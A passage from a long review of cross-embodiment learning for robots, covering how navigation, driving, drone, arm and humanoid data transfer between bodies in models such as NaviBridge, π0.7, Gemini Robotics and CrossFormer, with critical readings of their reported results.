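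The format keeps the decision about where to go and discards almost everything that differs between the bodies, including height. In the main drone tests, the simulator took the altitude from a reference flight, so the model chose only a horizontal path.

| Test | Specialist | Joint indoor–outdoor model | NaviBridge (all four sources) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score (out of 100) | 35.19 | – | 40.74 |
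| Drone success | 41.97% | – | 55.46% |
| Indoor robot success | 93.75% | 96.67% | 95.42% |
| Outdoor robot success | 89.33% | 93.78% | 93.33% |

The driving score combines safety, obedience to road rules, progress and comfort. NaviBridge beat the specialist in every row. But once the ground robots had each other's data, adding data from drones and cars didn't help them further. NaviBridge completed three fewer of the 240 indoor tasks and one fewer of the 225 outdoor tasks than the joint indoor–outdoor model, a difference too small to mean much.

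The outdoor ground specialist's success outdoors was a poor guide to its success indoors. It succeeded on only 23.75% of indoor tasks, whereas the indoor specialist succeeded on 68.00% of outdoor ones with about a tenth of the training data. About 93% of the indoor training samples came from routes that passed within half a metre of an obstacle, so the indoor specialist got a lot of practice at moving through tight spaces, which should also be useful outside. The tests also account for some of the gap, because a single collision counted as failure indoors, whereas an outdoor robot could have two and still succeed.

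### How much did driving gain?

NaviBridge trained for much longer in total than the driving specialist, which complicates the comparison. Kong and colleagues also compared the two after each had processed the same number of driving samples, counting repeats, and NaviBridge scored 35.23 to the specialist's 30.30. The specialist probably didn't need more training on the same data, since it had gone through each driving sample about 65 times by its best result.

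The same figures show that the driving score is unstable. NaviBridge reached 40.74 slightly before the point of that comparison, then fell by 5.5 points over about a thousand further training updates. That drop is as large as its advantage over the specialist in the table. The evidence that the other data helped driving is fairly good, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

In another experiment, recordings from robots and drones could replace roughly half of the driving data, but not three quarters. When the researchers trained the joint model on half of each source, it scored 36.55 on driving, slightly more than the specialist trained on all the driving data. With a quarter of each source, it scored 32.42, less than the specialist.

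### What carried over and what it cost

Most of the improvement in driving came from safer and steadier plans. In 5,462 situations faced by both models, 62.05% of NaviBridge's predicted paths avoided collisions, stayed on the road, kept to the correct direction and obeyed traffic lights, compared with 58.35% of the other model's. NaviBridge's successive plans were also consistent much more often. But its score for progress along the road was 3.04 points lower in the second stage of the benchmark, and where both models' paths were safe, NaviBridge's were 1.7% shorter on average.

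NaviBridge might only have seemed safer because it planned shorter paths, which give a car less opportunity to leave the road. To check this, the researchers looked for places where one model's car left the road and the other's did not. In 203 cases, NaviBridge drove safely past the spot where the specialist had gone off, while the reverse happened in 125. NaviBridge was therefore better at following the road, and the shorter paths explain only part of the improvement.

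The model could plausibly have learned to avoid obstacles from the ground-robot data. Nearly 40% of the outdoor samples came from recordings made specifically to show obstacle avoidance, and more than half of the ordinary indoor samples came from routes at least 20% longer than a straight line. Going around a bench is much like going around a parked van when the output is a series of waypoints.

Training on ground-robot data may also have made NaviBridge stop too soon. A robot sent to a particular spot slows down and halts there, so its last few waypoints bunch together. About 16% of the ground-robot samples contained such repeated waypoints, compared with ten of the 53,100 driving samples. A taxi mid-route usually has to keep going, so it makes less progress if the model tends to slow down.

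The drones needed that habit because the drone specialist often reached its destination and then flew away again. In 1,794 simulated flights, it came within 20 metres of the goal 1,350 times but finished farther away than that on 597 of those flights. NaviBridge came within 20 metres 1,398 times and finished farther away on 403. Better stopping accounted for 194 of NaviBridge's 242 additional successes, and reaching more destinations accounted for the other 48.

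These explanations fit the data, but Kong and colleagues did not confirm them with an ablation that left out the obstacle-avoidance recordings or the final moments of each robot's journey.

### Did the other machines gain from driving?

Driving made up only about 0.6% of NaviBridge's dataset (53,100 of 8.61 million samples) and 5% of the samples drawn during training. The researchers did not train a version on the other three sources without driving, so their experiment shows that driving can gain from other machines' data, but not that the drones gained from driving. The drones might have improved just as much from the ground robots' data alone, especially since most of their gain came from learning to stop, and the driving data had very few examples of stopping.

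This is transfer in the wrong direction for someone who wants to use progress in driving to predict progress elsewhere. DroNet is better evidence for transfer out of driving, because its training data came entirely from road users. But it was a zero-shot test, so it doesn't show how much driving data would help a developer who already has plenty of drone recordings.

Data about a robot's own mistakes can also help more than a large amount of data from other machines. Adding about 1.9 million drone and driving samples did not help the ground robots. Kong and colleagues then ran the joint indoor–outdoor model in simulated buildings and trained it on 83,600 examples of how to recover from the mistakes it made there. Indoor success rose from 96.67% to 100%, and outdoor success rose slightly. Training for longer on the original data lowered both success rates.

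### Simulators, recordings and real machines

All of NaviBridge's scores come from simulation or from predictions that software scored afterwards. The tests on real machines were demonstrations, without success rates.

A four-legged robot and a drone both acted on the model's predictions in a closed loop. With no extra real-world training, the four-legged robot started facing a wall, turned into a corridor, passed an escalator and followed a counter to a bakery. Each set of waypoints took about 0.8 seconds to compute. For the drone, the researchers fine-tuned the model on one demonstration flight for each of four routes. The drone then followed written directions, phrased like speech, on those four routes and a fifth.

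The car test was much easier. Local road rules limited vehicle testing, so a person drove while a camera recorded the journey, and NaviBridge predicted waypoints from the recording. Bad predictions therefore had no effect on the car. The drive covered 754 metres in about six minutes, an average of less than 8 km/h. When the car approached a closed parking barrier, which never appeared in the driving data, the predicted path shortened, then lengthened again after the barrier opened. Kong and colleagues suggest that this came from the outdoor robots' data, which included similar situations. But the human driver was also stopping for the barrier, and the model received the last few images from the car's camera, so it could have picked up some of the change in speed from those.

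## Does skill transfer from one robot arm or humanoid to another?

Cars, drones and robot dogs can share training data fairly easily when a model outputs only a path along the ground. Data from different robot arms is harder to combine. Picking up a mug depends on the gripper's exact position, its angle and how firmly it closes, and the commands that achieve this differ from arm to arm.

### Why one arm's recordings can mislead another

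If a longer arm copies the joint angles that a shorter arm uses to reach a mug, it will reach past the mug. An arm with seven joints can't copy one with six without a rule for the extra joint. Cameras also cause trouble for arms, as they do for cars. For example, a wider gripper fills more of the wrist camera's image, so a policy may misjudge the distance to the mug.

Robots also take commands in different formats. *SPACE* lists four common ones. A command can specify joint angles or the gripper's position and orientation, and either can be given as a target ("go to this point") or a change ("go 2 centimetres left").

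Even two arms that use the same format may respond differently to the same command. Controllers follow commands imperfectly, so an arm told to move 10 millimetres may move only 8. A remote operator compensates by pushing a little further, and the software records the exaggerated command. A policy trained on such recordings will overshoot on a more responsive arm and fall short on a less responsive one.

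### Ways to combine different bodies

The simplest remedy is a shared action space, in which developers describe every robot's movements in the same terms, usually by how the gripper moves. "Two centimetres left, then rotate ten degrees" means the same thing for a short arm and a long one, and each robot's own software works out the joint angles. A shared action space doesn't help when the bodies differ in what they can do. A short arm can't reach everything a long one can, and a five-fingered hand has no single equivalent of a half-closed gripper.

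Developers can instead give each body its own output module. All the robots share one large network, which processes images and instructions and passes its internal summary to a small module that produces commands for one robot. The large network can learn to recognise a mug from every robot's recordings, while each module learns only from its own robot's. But a new robot has no module, so developers must collect recordings from it to train one before it can do anything.

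Another approach is to align the network's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes from each set of camera images and joint readings. The network may produce very different lists for a small white arm and a heavy grey one closing on the same cup, and then what it learned from the first arm won't help with the second. Developers can train it to produce similar lists whenever two robots are doing the same thing, for example by giving it recordings of both robots at the same stage of the same task. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that data from varied grippers helped much more when it included matched demonstrations. Some researchers go further and have the network learn an abstract code for actions that all the robots share. According to *SPACE*, such a policy still needs fine-tuning before a particular robot can carry out its actions.

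Google DeepMind calls its approach "motion transfer." *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes it as a new model architecture and training recipe that aligns the different robots and extracts what they have in common. The paper doesn't explain how the architecture differs from an ordinary vision-language-action model or what the recipe rewards during training, so outsiders can judge motion transfer by its results but can't reproduce it.

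### Changing only the action format

In *SPACE*, Haeone Lee and colleagues tested how much the action format alone matters. They fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, in two ways. One policy learned to predict the recorded commands, which is the usual method. The other learned to predict how far the gripper had actually moved from one moment to the next.

A predicted movement isn't yet a command, so the second policy needs a translator, which the researchers call an Action Adapter:

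command = *W* × intended movement + *b*

To set *W* and *b*, the robot makes ten short sequences of random movements, which takes less than a minute. Software then finds the values that best relate each command to the movement it produced. If the arm covers only 80% of the commanded distance, the adapter turns an intended movement of 10 millimetres into a command of 12.5 millimetres. The adapter keeps adjusting the values while the robot works, since an arm may respond differently when it holds something heavy.

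In the zero-shot cloth test, both policies learned to sweep a cloth across a table using only data from the UR5 arm, then ran on the FR3. The command policy failed all 50 attempts because the FR3 kept stopping short. The movement policy succeeded in 92% of attempts, but its success rate fell to zero on every task when the researchers bypassed the adapter and sent the predicted movements straight to the arm.

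On the three tasks with some FR3 demonstrations, predicting movements instead of commands raised success by an average of 30%. The gain was 50% when the researchers combined ten robot demonstrations with 550 recordings from a hand-held gripper. Hand-held grippers record movements but no robot commands, so predicting movements also makes it easier to use data that people collect without a robot.

Transfer could fail even between two FR3 arms. Lee's team recorded a sequence of commands on one arm and replayed it 50 times on each. The gripper strayed 6.3 millimetres from the recorded path on the original arm and 32.6 millimetres on the other. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations of moving a box succeeded 98% of the time on the original arm but 18% on the second, where the movement policy succeeded 84% of the time. The researchers suspect the causes are wear, manufacturing differences and small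 setup details such as cable tension.

These results make past failures of transfer harder to interpret. A researcher who had tried only the usual commands would have concluded that UR5 data is worthless for sweeping a cloth with an FR3, even though the data contained nearly everything the policy needed. But the tasks were fairly simple, such as stacking cups and moving a doll between bowls. Describing where the gripper goes leaves out how hard it should press, so this approach might help much less with scrubbing a pan.

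The cloth test was also zero-shot only with respect to the fine-tuning data, because π0.5 had already been trained on data from several kinds of robot before Lee and colleagues used it.

### Why scarcity matters

*Open X-Embodiment* was the best-known early attempt to pool data from many arms. A large group of laboratories published it in 2023, after combining their recordings and training models called RT-X on them. On four of five small datasets, an RT-X model beat the method each laboratory had developed for its own data. When a robot already had plenty of recordings, the same model did not beat one trained only on that robot's data.

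When a laboratory has plenty of its own data, the specialist is harder to beat and data from other robots adds less. A laboratory with 50 recordings of one cupboard can learn about many more handles and hinges from other laboratories' data, but one with 100,000 varied recordings probably has most of that variety already.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* found a similar pattern in 2025 with two-armed ALOHA and Franka robots and Apollo, a humanoid. The team compared models trained on data from one robot, on data from all three, and on data from all three with motion transfer.

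| Robot | Its own data | Effect of adding the other robots' data | Further effect of motion transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Plentiful | Small | Clear gain |
| Franka | Moderate | Gain | Further gain |
| Apollo | Scarce | Largest gain | Smaller |

The Gemini team suggests that motion transfer helped Apollo less because a humanoid is so different from the other two robots. That may be right, but Apollo also had the least data, and three robots are too few to separate the two explanations. The comparison between models is more reliable because the team alternated between them on the same real robots, so a change in lighting or a worn gripper would have affected every model's results.

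### Tasks that only another robot had practised

RT-X showed that pooled data could help a robot that had some data of its own. The Gemini team also tried to transfer skills to a robot that had never practised them, which few earlier projects had demonstrated. They chose 28 tasks that appeared in one robot's data but not in another's.

ALOHA's recordings were mostly of work on a tabletop, while Franka's included tools hanging on a vertical panel. The team tested ALOHA on ten tasks that involved hanging up and taking down objects, Franka on 11 tasks from ALOHA or Apollo, such as opening drawers, and Apollo on seven tasks from ALOHA, including pushing a wardrobe door. Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly. The model with motion transfer did much better and completed some tasks outright.

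Many of the published scores measure progress through a task, and they can be much higher than the success rate. In a test that involved hanging a roll of tape, a robot that tried to put it on the hook and failed still scored 0.9 out of 1. On a separate set of tests for ALOHA, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page reports progress scores of 0.83 on familiar tasks, 0.81 when the scene looked different and 0.54 when the task required new movements. The model therefore performed much better with a changed scene than with new movements, although the tasks in each group were different.

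### Folding a shirt on a different robot

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. In the accompanying paper, Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a VLA with about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It works together with two other models:

1. A language model chooses the next small step, such as "open the fridge door". A person can do this instead.
2. An image generator with 14 billion parameters draws what the robot's cameras should show once the step is complete. It draws new pictures when the step changes or after four seconds.
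3. The VLA receives these pictures, the instruction, the robot's joint positions and images from up to four cameras, including recent ones. Its largest part is a four-billion-parameter VLM.
4. A smaller part, with 860 million parameters, starts from random numbers and refines them five times into a sequence of 50 actions. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these, and the VLA then predicts again.

The training data came from many robots with one or two arms, some fixed and some on wheels, and from first-person videos recorded by people. It also included web data and earlier models' attempts at tasks, even failed ones. A policy that imitated all of this would copy the mistakes, so the developers labelled recordings with their speed, their quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot had made a mistake. When they run the robot, they ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

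To test whether the labels helped, Ai's team trained eight versions on growing amounts of laundry data, adding the worst demonstrations last. As the data grew, performance kept improving in the versions trained with labels but could fall in those trained without them.

The team then tested each task on a robot that had no recordings of that task. Even π0.5 could set a table on a new robot when several other kinds of robot had practised it. Only the larger UR5e arms had practised putting a pouch in a backpack. When a small two-armed robot tried this task, π0.5 did very badly but the later models did well. π0.7 had the clearest advantage over older models when a single UR5e arm put shirts in a bag. The small robot had done this by holding the bag open with one arm and inserting the shirt with the other, but the taller UR5e could drop the shirt in.

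Folding a T-shirt was harder because it takes a series of precise grasps. Most of the folding recordings came from the small robot. None came from the UR5e, which is longer, much heavier, and mounted with its arms at the sides of the table. Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 on a pair of UR5e arms with ten people controlling the same arms remotely. These operators averaged 375 hours of experience, which put them in the top 2% of the company's operators by hours, but they had never folded a shirt with the UR5e and had no practice before the test.

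| | Average progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, with generated images | 85.6% | 80% |
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

Success required full marks for all three folds and for neatness. The operators and the robot had similar success rates, but the robot made less progress in its failed attempts. If every success counts as 100% progress, failed attempts averaged about 53% progress for the operators and about 28% for the robot.

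The paper also leaves some doubt about the numbers. Each operator made three attempts, 30 in total, but 30 equally weighted attempts can't produce a result of 80.6%, since 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%. Ai and colleagues don't say how many attempts the robot made. If it also made 30, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, so the test can't show that it was as good as the operators. The operators might also have improved quickly with practice.

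It is still impressive that the UR5e could fold the shirt at all, and it didn't just copy the small robot's movements. Operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 reached straight down, which suits the position of that robot's arms better. Ai and colleagues present this as a new strategy, but the policy may have partly learned it from recordings of the UR5e doing tasks other than folding, which it had no UR5e data for.

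The result could save robot makers money. Operators find it hard to control the heavy UR5e precisely, so a company could instead record a delicate task on cheap, light arms and then run it on industrial ones.

### Coaching a robot through a new appliance

π0.7 also attempted tasks that its developers had not deliberately recorded on any robot. In one, it had to open an air fryer, put a sweet potato inside and close it again. The researchers say that simply asking for the whole task would not work. A person instead gave one instruction at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato". With this coaching, π0.7 did much better than the earlier models, which mostly failed to follow the instructions.

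The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train the language model that chooses each step. Afterwards the robot could load the air fryer without a person's help, about as well as it had with coaching. They didn't have to collect any new recordings of arm movements.

In the coached test, the person planned the task and the policy only had to produce the movements. Opening an air fryer requires much the same pull as opening a drawer, so the result is evidence that short movements can carry over to new tasks. It is weaker evidence that a robot can work out what to do with an unfamiliar machine. Similar appliances appeared in the human videos and in robot data from other organisations, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much training data they can't be sure which tasks are truly new.

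An ablation supports the claim that training on varied tasks helps a robot with new ones. The researchers removed the most varied fifth of their robot data from one model's training, and a random fifth from another's. The model that lost the varied data did much worse than the other on short tasks it had not been trained on, such as scooping rice into a cooker. Both models had the same amount of data, so the difference came from what the data contained.

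Google DeepMind also separated planning from movement by having the same planning model direct either a vision-language-action model (VLA) or a person operating the robot. In *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), the planner scored 60% with the VLA and 74% with the person. Better movement would therefore have fixed some of the failures, but the score was still 26 points short of perfect when a person operated the robot.

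### New arms and whole humanoids

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) says the company's earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, whereas this one can also make it walk and crouch. A smaller version, On-Device 2, runs on the robot itself and uses motion transfer. Parada says developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape and sensors are very different.

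Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a model card, gives results for two robots that the model first encountered during fine-tuning. As the amount of data per task grew, success rose as follows:

| New robot | Previous model | On-Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

On-Device 2 clearly learned faster than its predecessor, but the two models differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much the other robots' data contributed. A test of that would compare On-Device 2 with a similar model that had no earlier robot training. Even after adapting to a new body, the SO101, the model still failed almost half the time. Google DeepMind lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints among the model's limitations.

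The larger Gemini Robotics 2 model used the same weights to control three combinations of robot and hands. Utomo reproduces the success rates that Google DeepMind published.

| Robot and hands | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 humanoid, SharpaWave five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
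| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Insert a part precisely | 89.6% |
| | Assemble varied sets of tools | 78.9% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

The same hand succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Utomo plausibly explains that unscrewing leaves more room for error, while screwing in requires the robot to keep the bulb aligned as it turns. Utomo also concludes that more complicated hands led to worse results, but the table can't establish that because the grippers and the five-fingered hands did different tasks.

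The same weights control all three bodies, but that doesn't prove that training on one body improved performance on another. The table has no results for a model trained on only one of the bodies, a comparison the 2025 report did make.

A walking humanoid must also keep its balance while its arms move. Researchers who transfer this kind of control usually share the general form of a movement across robots and train the balancing separately for each one. *TRACE* (2026) reuses what a network has learned about human-like motions but specialises the feedback control for each new humanoid. It notes that shared policies can be less accurate and stable than ones built for a single robot. *X-WBC* (2026) likewise combines a shared framework with separate execution for each robot. Both approaches are consistent with Abe and colleagues' simulations, in which training a single policy for 16 robots left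 two humanoids almost unable to walk.

A controller can also be fine-tuned for a new robot. In *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026), researchers took a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid, converted its training motions to fit another humanoid, the Maker L01, and trained the controller further on them. The L01 could then do household and industrial jobs while a person directed its movements. The demonstration did not include success rates, so it shows that the transfer is possible but not how well it works.

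### What outside testing exists

Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind built their models, chose the tasks and scored the attempts. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes that Google DeepMind's announcement contains no independent test results. Press coverage doesn't provide any either. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, for example, repeats the company's own numbers for the light bulb and the bags. Outsiders can't freely check those numbers because only selected partners have access to the models that control robots.

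*SPACE* comes closest to an outside test, since its researchers, from two South Korean universities and a company called Config, fine-tuned a Physical Intelligence model themselves. The model's score fell from 98% on one arm to 18% on another of the same make, a much worse result than the shirt-folding one. But the researchers used the older π0.5 and only 50 demonstrations from one arm, so the result is weak evidence of how π0.7 would do.

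Newer models are also coming out faster than anyone is likely to test them. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA in the announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) reports that the company designed it to learn faster and work more reliably. The success rates above are for the July model.

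### New bodies, new tasks or new pairings?

It helps to ask what the training data already contained in each of the main tests.

| Test | Data from this robot | Data on this task |
|---|---|---|
| FR3 sweeps a cloth (*SPACE*) | None in fine-tuning | From another arm |
| ALOHA hangs up tools (Gemini Robotics 1.5) | From other tasks | From another robot |
| UR5e folds a shirt (π0.7) | From other tasks | From another robot |
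| SO101 and Dexmate (On-Device 2) | Only in fine-tuning | In fine-tuning |
| Robot loads an air fryer (π0.7) | From other tasks | None deliberately, but a person gave instructions |

The evidence for transfer between bodies is strong. In the ALOHA and UR5e tests, the model had data from the robot and data on the task, but none of that robot doing that task. This kind of transfer could greatly reduce the number of recordings needed. A company with ten kinds of robot and 100 tasks would need 1,000 sets of recordings to cover every combination, but only 100 if each task had to be recorded on just one robot.

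The evidence for transfer between tasks is weaker. π0.7 could reuse short movements in new situations, and varied practice helped it do so, but a person still had to break a long task into steps the first time. A robot that reliably unscrewed light bulbs mostly failed to screw them in, even though the two tasks are very similar.

None of these tests tried a new task on a new body without further data or coaching. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has practised, but only 60% to 80% of the time on a new task, or even just a new pairing of task and robot. A company that relied on transfer instead of recording the task on its own robot should therefore expect at least two to four times as many failures.

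## Does training on driving or navigation data make robots better at handling objects?

One robot arm can learn from another arm's data because both grasp things. Cars and delivery robots don't grasp anything, so an arm could learn only more general skills from their data, such as how to approach a target without hitting obstacles.

Yang, Glossop and colleagues tested this in *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (2024) by adding driving and navigation recordings to a robot arm's training data. Their policy learned from 18 datasets, of which ten came from robot arms, seven from mobile robots travelling through buildings, along pavements and over rough ground, and one from cars on public roads.

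### Turning a drive into a reach

The method depends on cameras that move with the robot or its gripper. When a wheeled robot with a forward-facing camera rolls towards a chair, the chair grows in the image, just as a block does when an arm with a camera on its wrist lowers its gripper towards it. If either camera moves left, everything in view shifts right. The researchers described actions by how they move the camera, so that similar action values would produce similar changes in the image on any robot.

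An arm's action consisted of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. The order and direction of the first three differed between arm datasets, so the researchers compared images from before and after sample movements, then swapped axes and flipped signs until the datasets roughly matched. They also scaled each dataset's actions to between −1 and 1 to make a car's movements in metres comparable with an arm's in centimetres. NaviBridge later scaled its waypoints in much the same way.

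The wrist camera points down towards the gripper, so driving forward was treated as lowering the gripper, while moving left stayed the same. Recordings from cars and wheeled robots filled in only these two of the seven numbers in each action. The other five were always zero, including the one that opens and closes the gripper. The policy could therefore learn from the navigation data how to approach objects, but the data contained no examples of grasping them.

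In every task, the policy received recent camera images and a goal image showing the result it should produce. During training, the goal image came from 20 to 40 steps later in the same recording. A wheeled robot's goal image might show the view from farther down a corridor, and an arm's might show the gripper around a block. Navigation and driving data together made up roughly half of the training samples.

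### Twenty more successes in a hundred attempts

The researchers tested the policy on a WidowX, a small arm with a two-fingered gripper and a wrist camera. They gave it five tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

| Task | Arm data only | With navigation data | With navigation and driving data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the correct one of two objects | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Pick the correct one of five familiar objects | 65% | 75% | 80% |
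| Pick the correct one of five unfamiliar objects | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Pick up food from the sink of a toy kitchen | 70% | 65% | 80% |
| Pick the correct object from a shelf whose position varied | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| Average | 51% | 64% | 71% |

The paper's main claim, a 20-point improvement over arm data alone, comes from the last column. With 100 attempts per policy, a gap that large would rarely occur by chance. The biggest gains came with the unfamiliar objects and the shelf, where the arm had to estimate its position in a scene unlike those it had trained in.

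Navigation data didn't replace demonstrations on the arm itself. The team spent eight hours recording 400 demonstrations on the WidowX and a similar arm, because they expected the policy to fail completely without this data. Public datasets were enough for the wheeled, legged and flying robots in the same project.

Recordings of other arms seem to have helped more than navigation and driving data. Most of the public arm datasets used cameras placed beside the arm. When Yang and colleagues trained without those images, average success on three of the tasks fell 25 percentage points, from 72% to 47%. Adding navigation and driving data had raised the average on the same three tasks by 18 points. The researchers did not test how much another eight hours of their own arm demonstrations would have added.

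### The arm got better at finding the target than at gripping it

Another experiment suggests what the arm gained. The team trained policies with and without navigation data, this time without road driving data, and tested them on the unfamiliar objects. They then repeated the comparison with policies that received no goal image.

| | Arm data only | With navigation data |
|---|---|---|
| Goal image: picked the correct object | 20% | 55% |
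| No goal image: picked any object | 40% | 45% |

(The 55% is one success in 20 more than the 50% in the earlier table, although the training data appear to be the same.)

When the arm had no goal image and only had to pick something up, training on navigation data added one success in 20 attempts. It added seven successes when the arm had a goal image and had to work out which object to approach and how to get there. This difference fits the way the researchers converted the data, since the navigation recordings never showed a gripper closing. But the samples are small and the two rows count different things, so the contrast is only suggestive.

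The team also measured how well a simple formula could predict the number of steps left before the goal from the network's internal numbers. With the unfamiliar objects, the formula explained 70% of the variation when the policy had trained on arm data alone, and 74% with navigation data. Navigation data had apparently helped the policy keep better track of its distance from the goal. Adding driving data left the figure at 74%.

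Navigation also matters to household robots because many of them have to move around. Yang's team ran their policy on Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base, using only one arm. The robot had to approach a table, pick up an egg and put it on a plate, though neither the table nor the egg was in the training data. The robot succeeded half the time. Failures often began with small errors in where the base stopped, which could leave the arm badly placed to pick up the egg. The robot was only partly new to the policy, because the team had already recorded data with the same type of arm. The abstract of the published version calls the robot "similar but novel".

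*UniWAM Technical Report* (2026) found a similar link between how accurately a robot positions its base and how well it handles objects. Its model controls robots that move around and manipulate objects. When the researchers removed a training signal for navigation, the average error in the base's position rose from 15.1 to 17.6 centimetres, and success on real tasks that combined moving with handling fell from 63.1% to 56.9%. A robot can therefore need good navigation to do housework even if learning to navigate doesn't improve its grip.

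### Some navigation data did serious harm

The team also added the navigation datasets to the arm data one at a time. Training on arm data alone gave an average success rate of 56% on the four tasks other than the shelf. Adding SACSoN, a set of indoor recordings, raised this to 64%. Adding either Seattle or TartanDrive, two sets from outdoor trails, lowered it to about 11%.

If the arm data were the same throughout, as they appear to have been, this is severe negative transfer. Yang and colleagues suggest that indoor recordings help because they contain sharp corners and objects with clear edges, as does a table covered with things to pick up. A forest trail has few of either. The two trail sets made up only about 4% of the samples in the full mixture, which may explain why they reduced performance so little there.

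This makes it hard to guess how road video would affect an arm. Kerbs, parked vans and lane markings have clear edges, but they are metres away and the car has to avoid them. TartanDrive was also the navigation dataset most like driving, since it was recorded from an off-road vehicle.

### Did the road driving add anything?

Most of the 20-point improvement came from the mobile robot data, which raised the average from 51% to 64%. Adding road driving data then raised it to 71%. An appendix gives results for other combinations, some of which include M3ED, a dataset the paper doesn't describe.

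| Data added to the arm data | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Driving and M3ED | 50% |
| Navigation | 64% |
| Navigation and M3ED | 67% |
| Navigation and driving | 71% |
| Navigation, driving and M3ED | 72% |

Adding driving data to navigation data alone raised performance by seven points, and adding it to navigation data plus M3ED raised it by five. But when the policy had no data from mobile robots, adding driving data and M3ED together didn't improve it. If an arm could learn something useful about approaching objects from road video, the benefit should probably have been largest in that case, because the policy hadn't already learned the same thing from mobile robot data.

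The seven-point gain could easily be luck. The policy trained with driving data had seven more successes in 100 attempts: three in the toy kitchen, three at the shelf and one with the familiar objects. Even if driving data made no difference, two policies would differ by at least that much in more than a quarter of such comparisons. Another table in the same paper appears to list this policy's success rate at the shelf as 50% instead of 65%, which would reduce the gain from driving data to four points.

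Driving data didn't clearly help the mobile robots either. On three of them, adding arm data to navigation data raised success by an average of 13 points. With driving data added as well, the improvement over navigation data alone was about 7 points.

But this was a fairly weak test of driving data. Road video made up a tenth of the training samples, and the policy had only 186 million parameters, compared with about five billion for π0.7. Size mattered a lot in the experiment, and a version with 27 million parameters averaged only 33% on the arm tasks. A larger model might get more out of the same video.

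### CrossFormer

Later in 2024, Doshi, Walke and colleagues trained a policy called CrossFormer on 900,000 recordings from 20 kinds of robot, including single arms, pairs of arms, wheeled robots and a four-legged robot (*Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning*). The navigation data came from GNM, and the researchers list no road-driving dataset.

CrossFormer uses a separate output module for each type of robot instead of converting everything into camera movements. The researchers compared it with the same design trained only on the target robot's data and with the best earlier method for each robot.

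| Policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| CrossFormer | 73% |
| Same design, target robot's data only | 67% |
| Best earlier methods | 51% |

The six-point lead over the specialists is the more relevant comparison for transfer, but Doshi and colleagues describe CrossFormer as matching the specialists and say their results "do not yet show significant positive transfer across embodiments". The 22-point lead over earlier methods may reflect those methods' different designs and, in some cases, different data. All three figures are averages over several robots, so they don't show how navigation data affected the arms.

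CrossFormer's design may have allowed less transfer from navigation to arms. It used one image-processing module for the mobile robots' cameras and others for the arms' cameras, so an arm could not directly reuse what the first module had learned about judging distance. Yang's policy used the same modules for both kinds of image.

However, Yang's policy failed every attempt when Doshi's team ran it on a WidowX arm with an over-the-shoulder camera. They suspect that it had learned too little from such views because it accepted only one camera image at a time. The benefit of navigation data in the earlier experiment may therefore depend on having a camera on the wrist, where reaching for an object looks similar to driving toward one.

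### Xiaomi's claim of strong transfer

In November 2025, Xiaomi, a Chinese company that makes phones and cars, released a single model for driving and household robotics. Its technical report, *MiMo-Embodied* (2025), claims that the two domains "exhibit strong positive transfer and mutually reinforce one another". This is the strongest published claim of a link between driving and manipulation. Unlike the experiments above, the report includes an ablation in which driving data make up half of the comparison.

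Xiaomi tested the model, a VLM with seven billion parameters, on 12 driving benchmarks and 17 robot benchmarks. Five of the robot benchmarks measure affordance prediction, which means finding where to grasp an object or put it down. Nine cover spatial relationships and three cover planning. The ablation starts from an existing model, MiMo-VL, and varies its further training.

| Further training | Affordance | Spatial | Planning | Robot average | Driving average |
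|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot data only | 58.9 | 61.0 | 44.6 | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving data only | 26.3 | 56.3 | 39.3 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.6 | 62.0 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in stages | 65.6 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 63.7 | 63.4 |

(The report's text gives the staged model's robot average as 62.4, but its 17 individual scores average 63.7, as in the table.)

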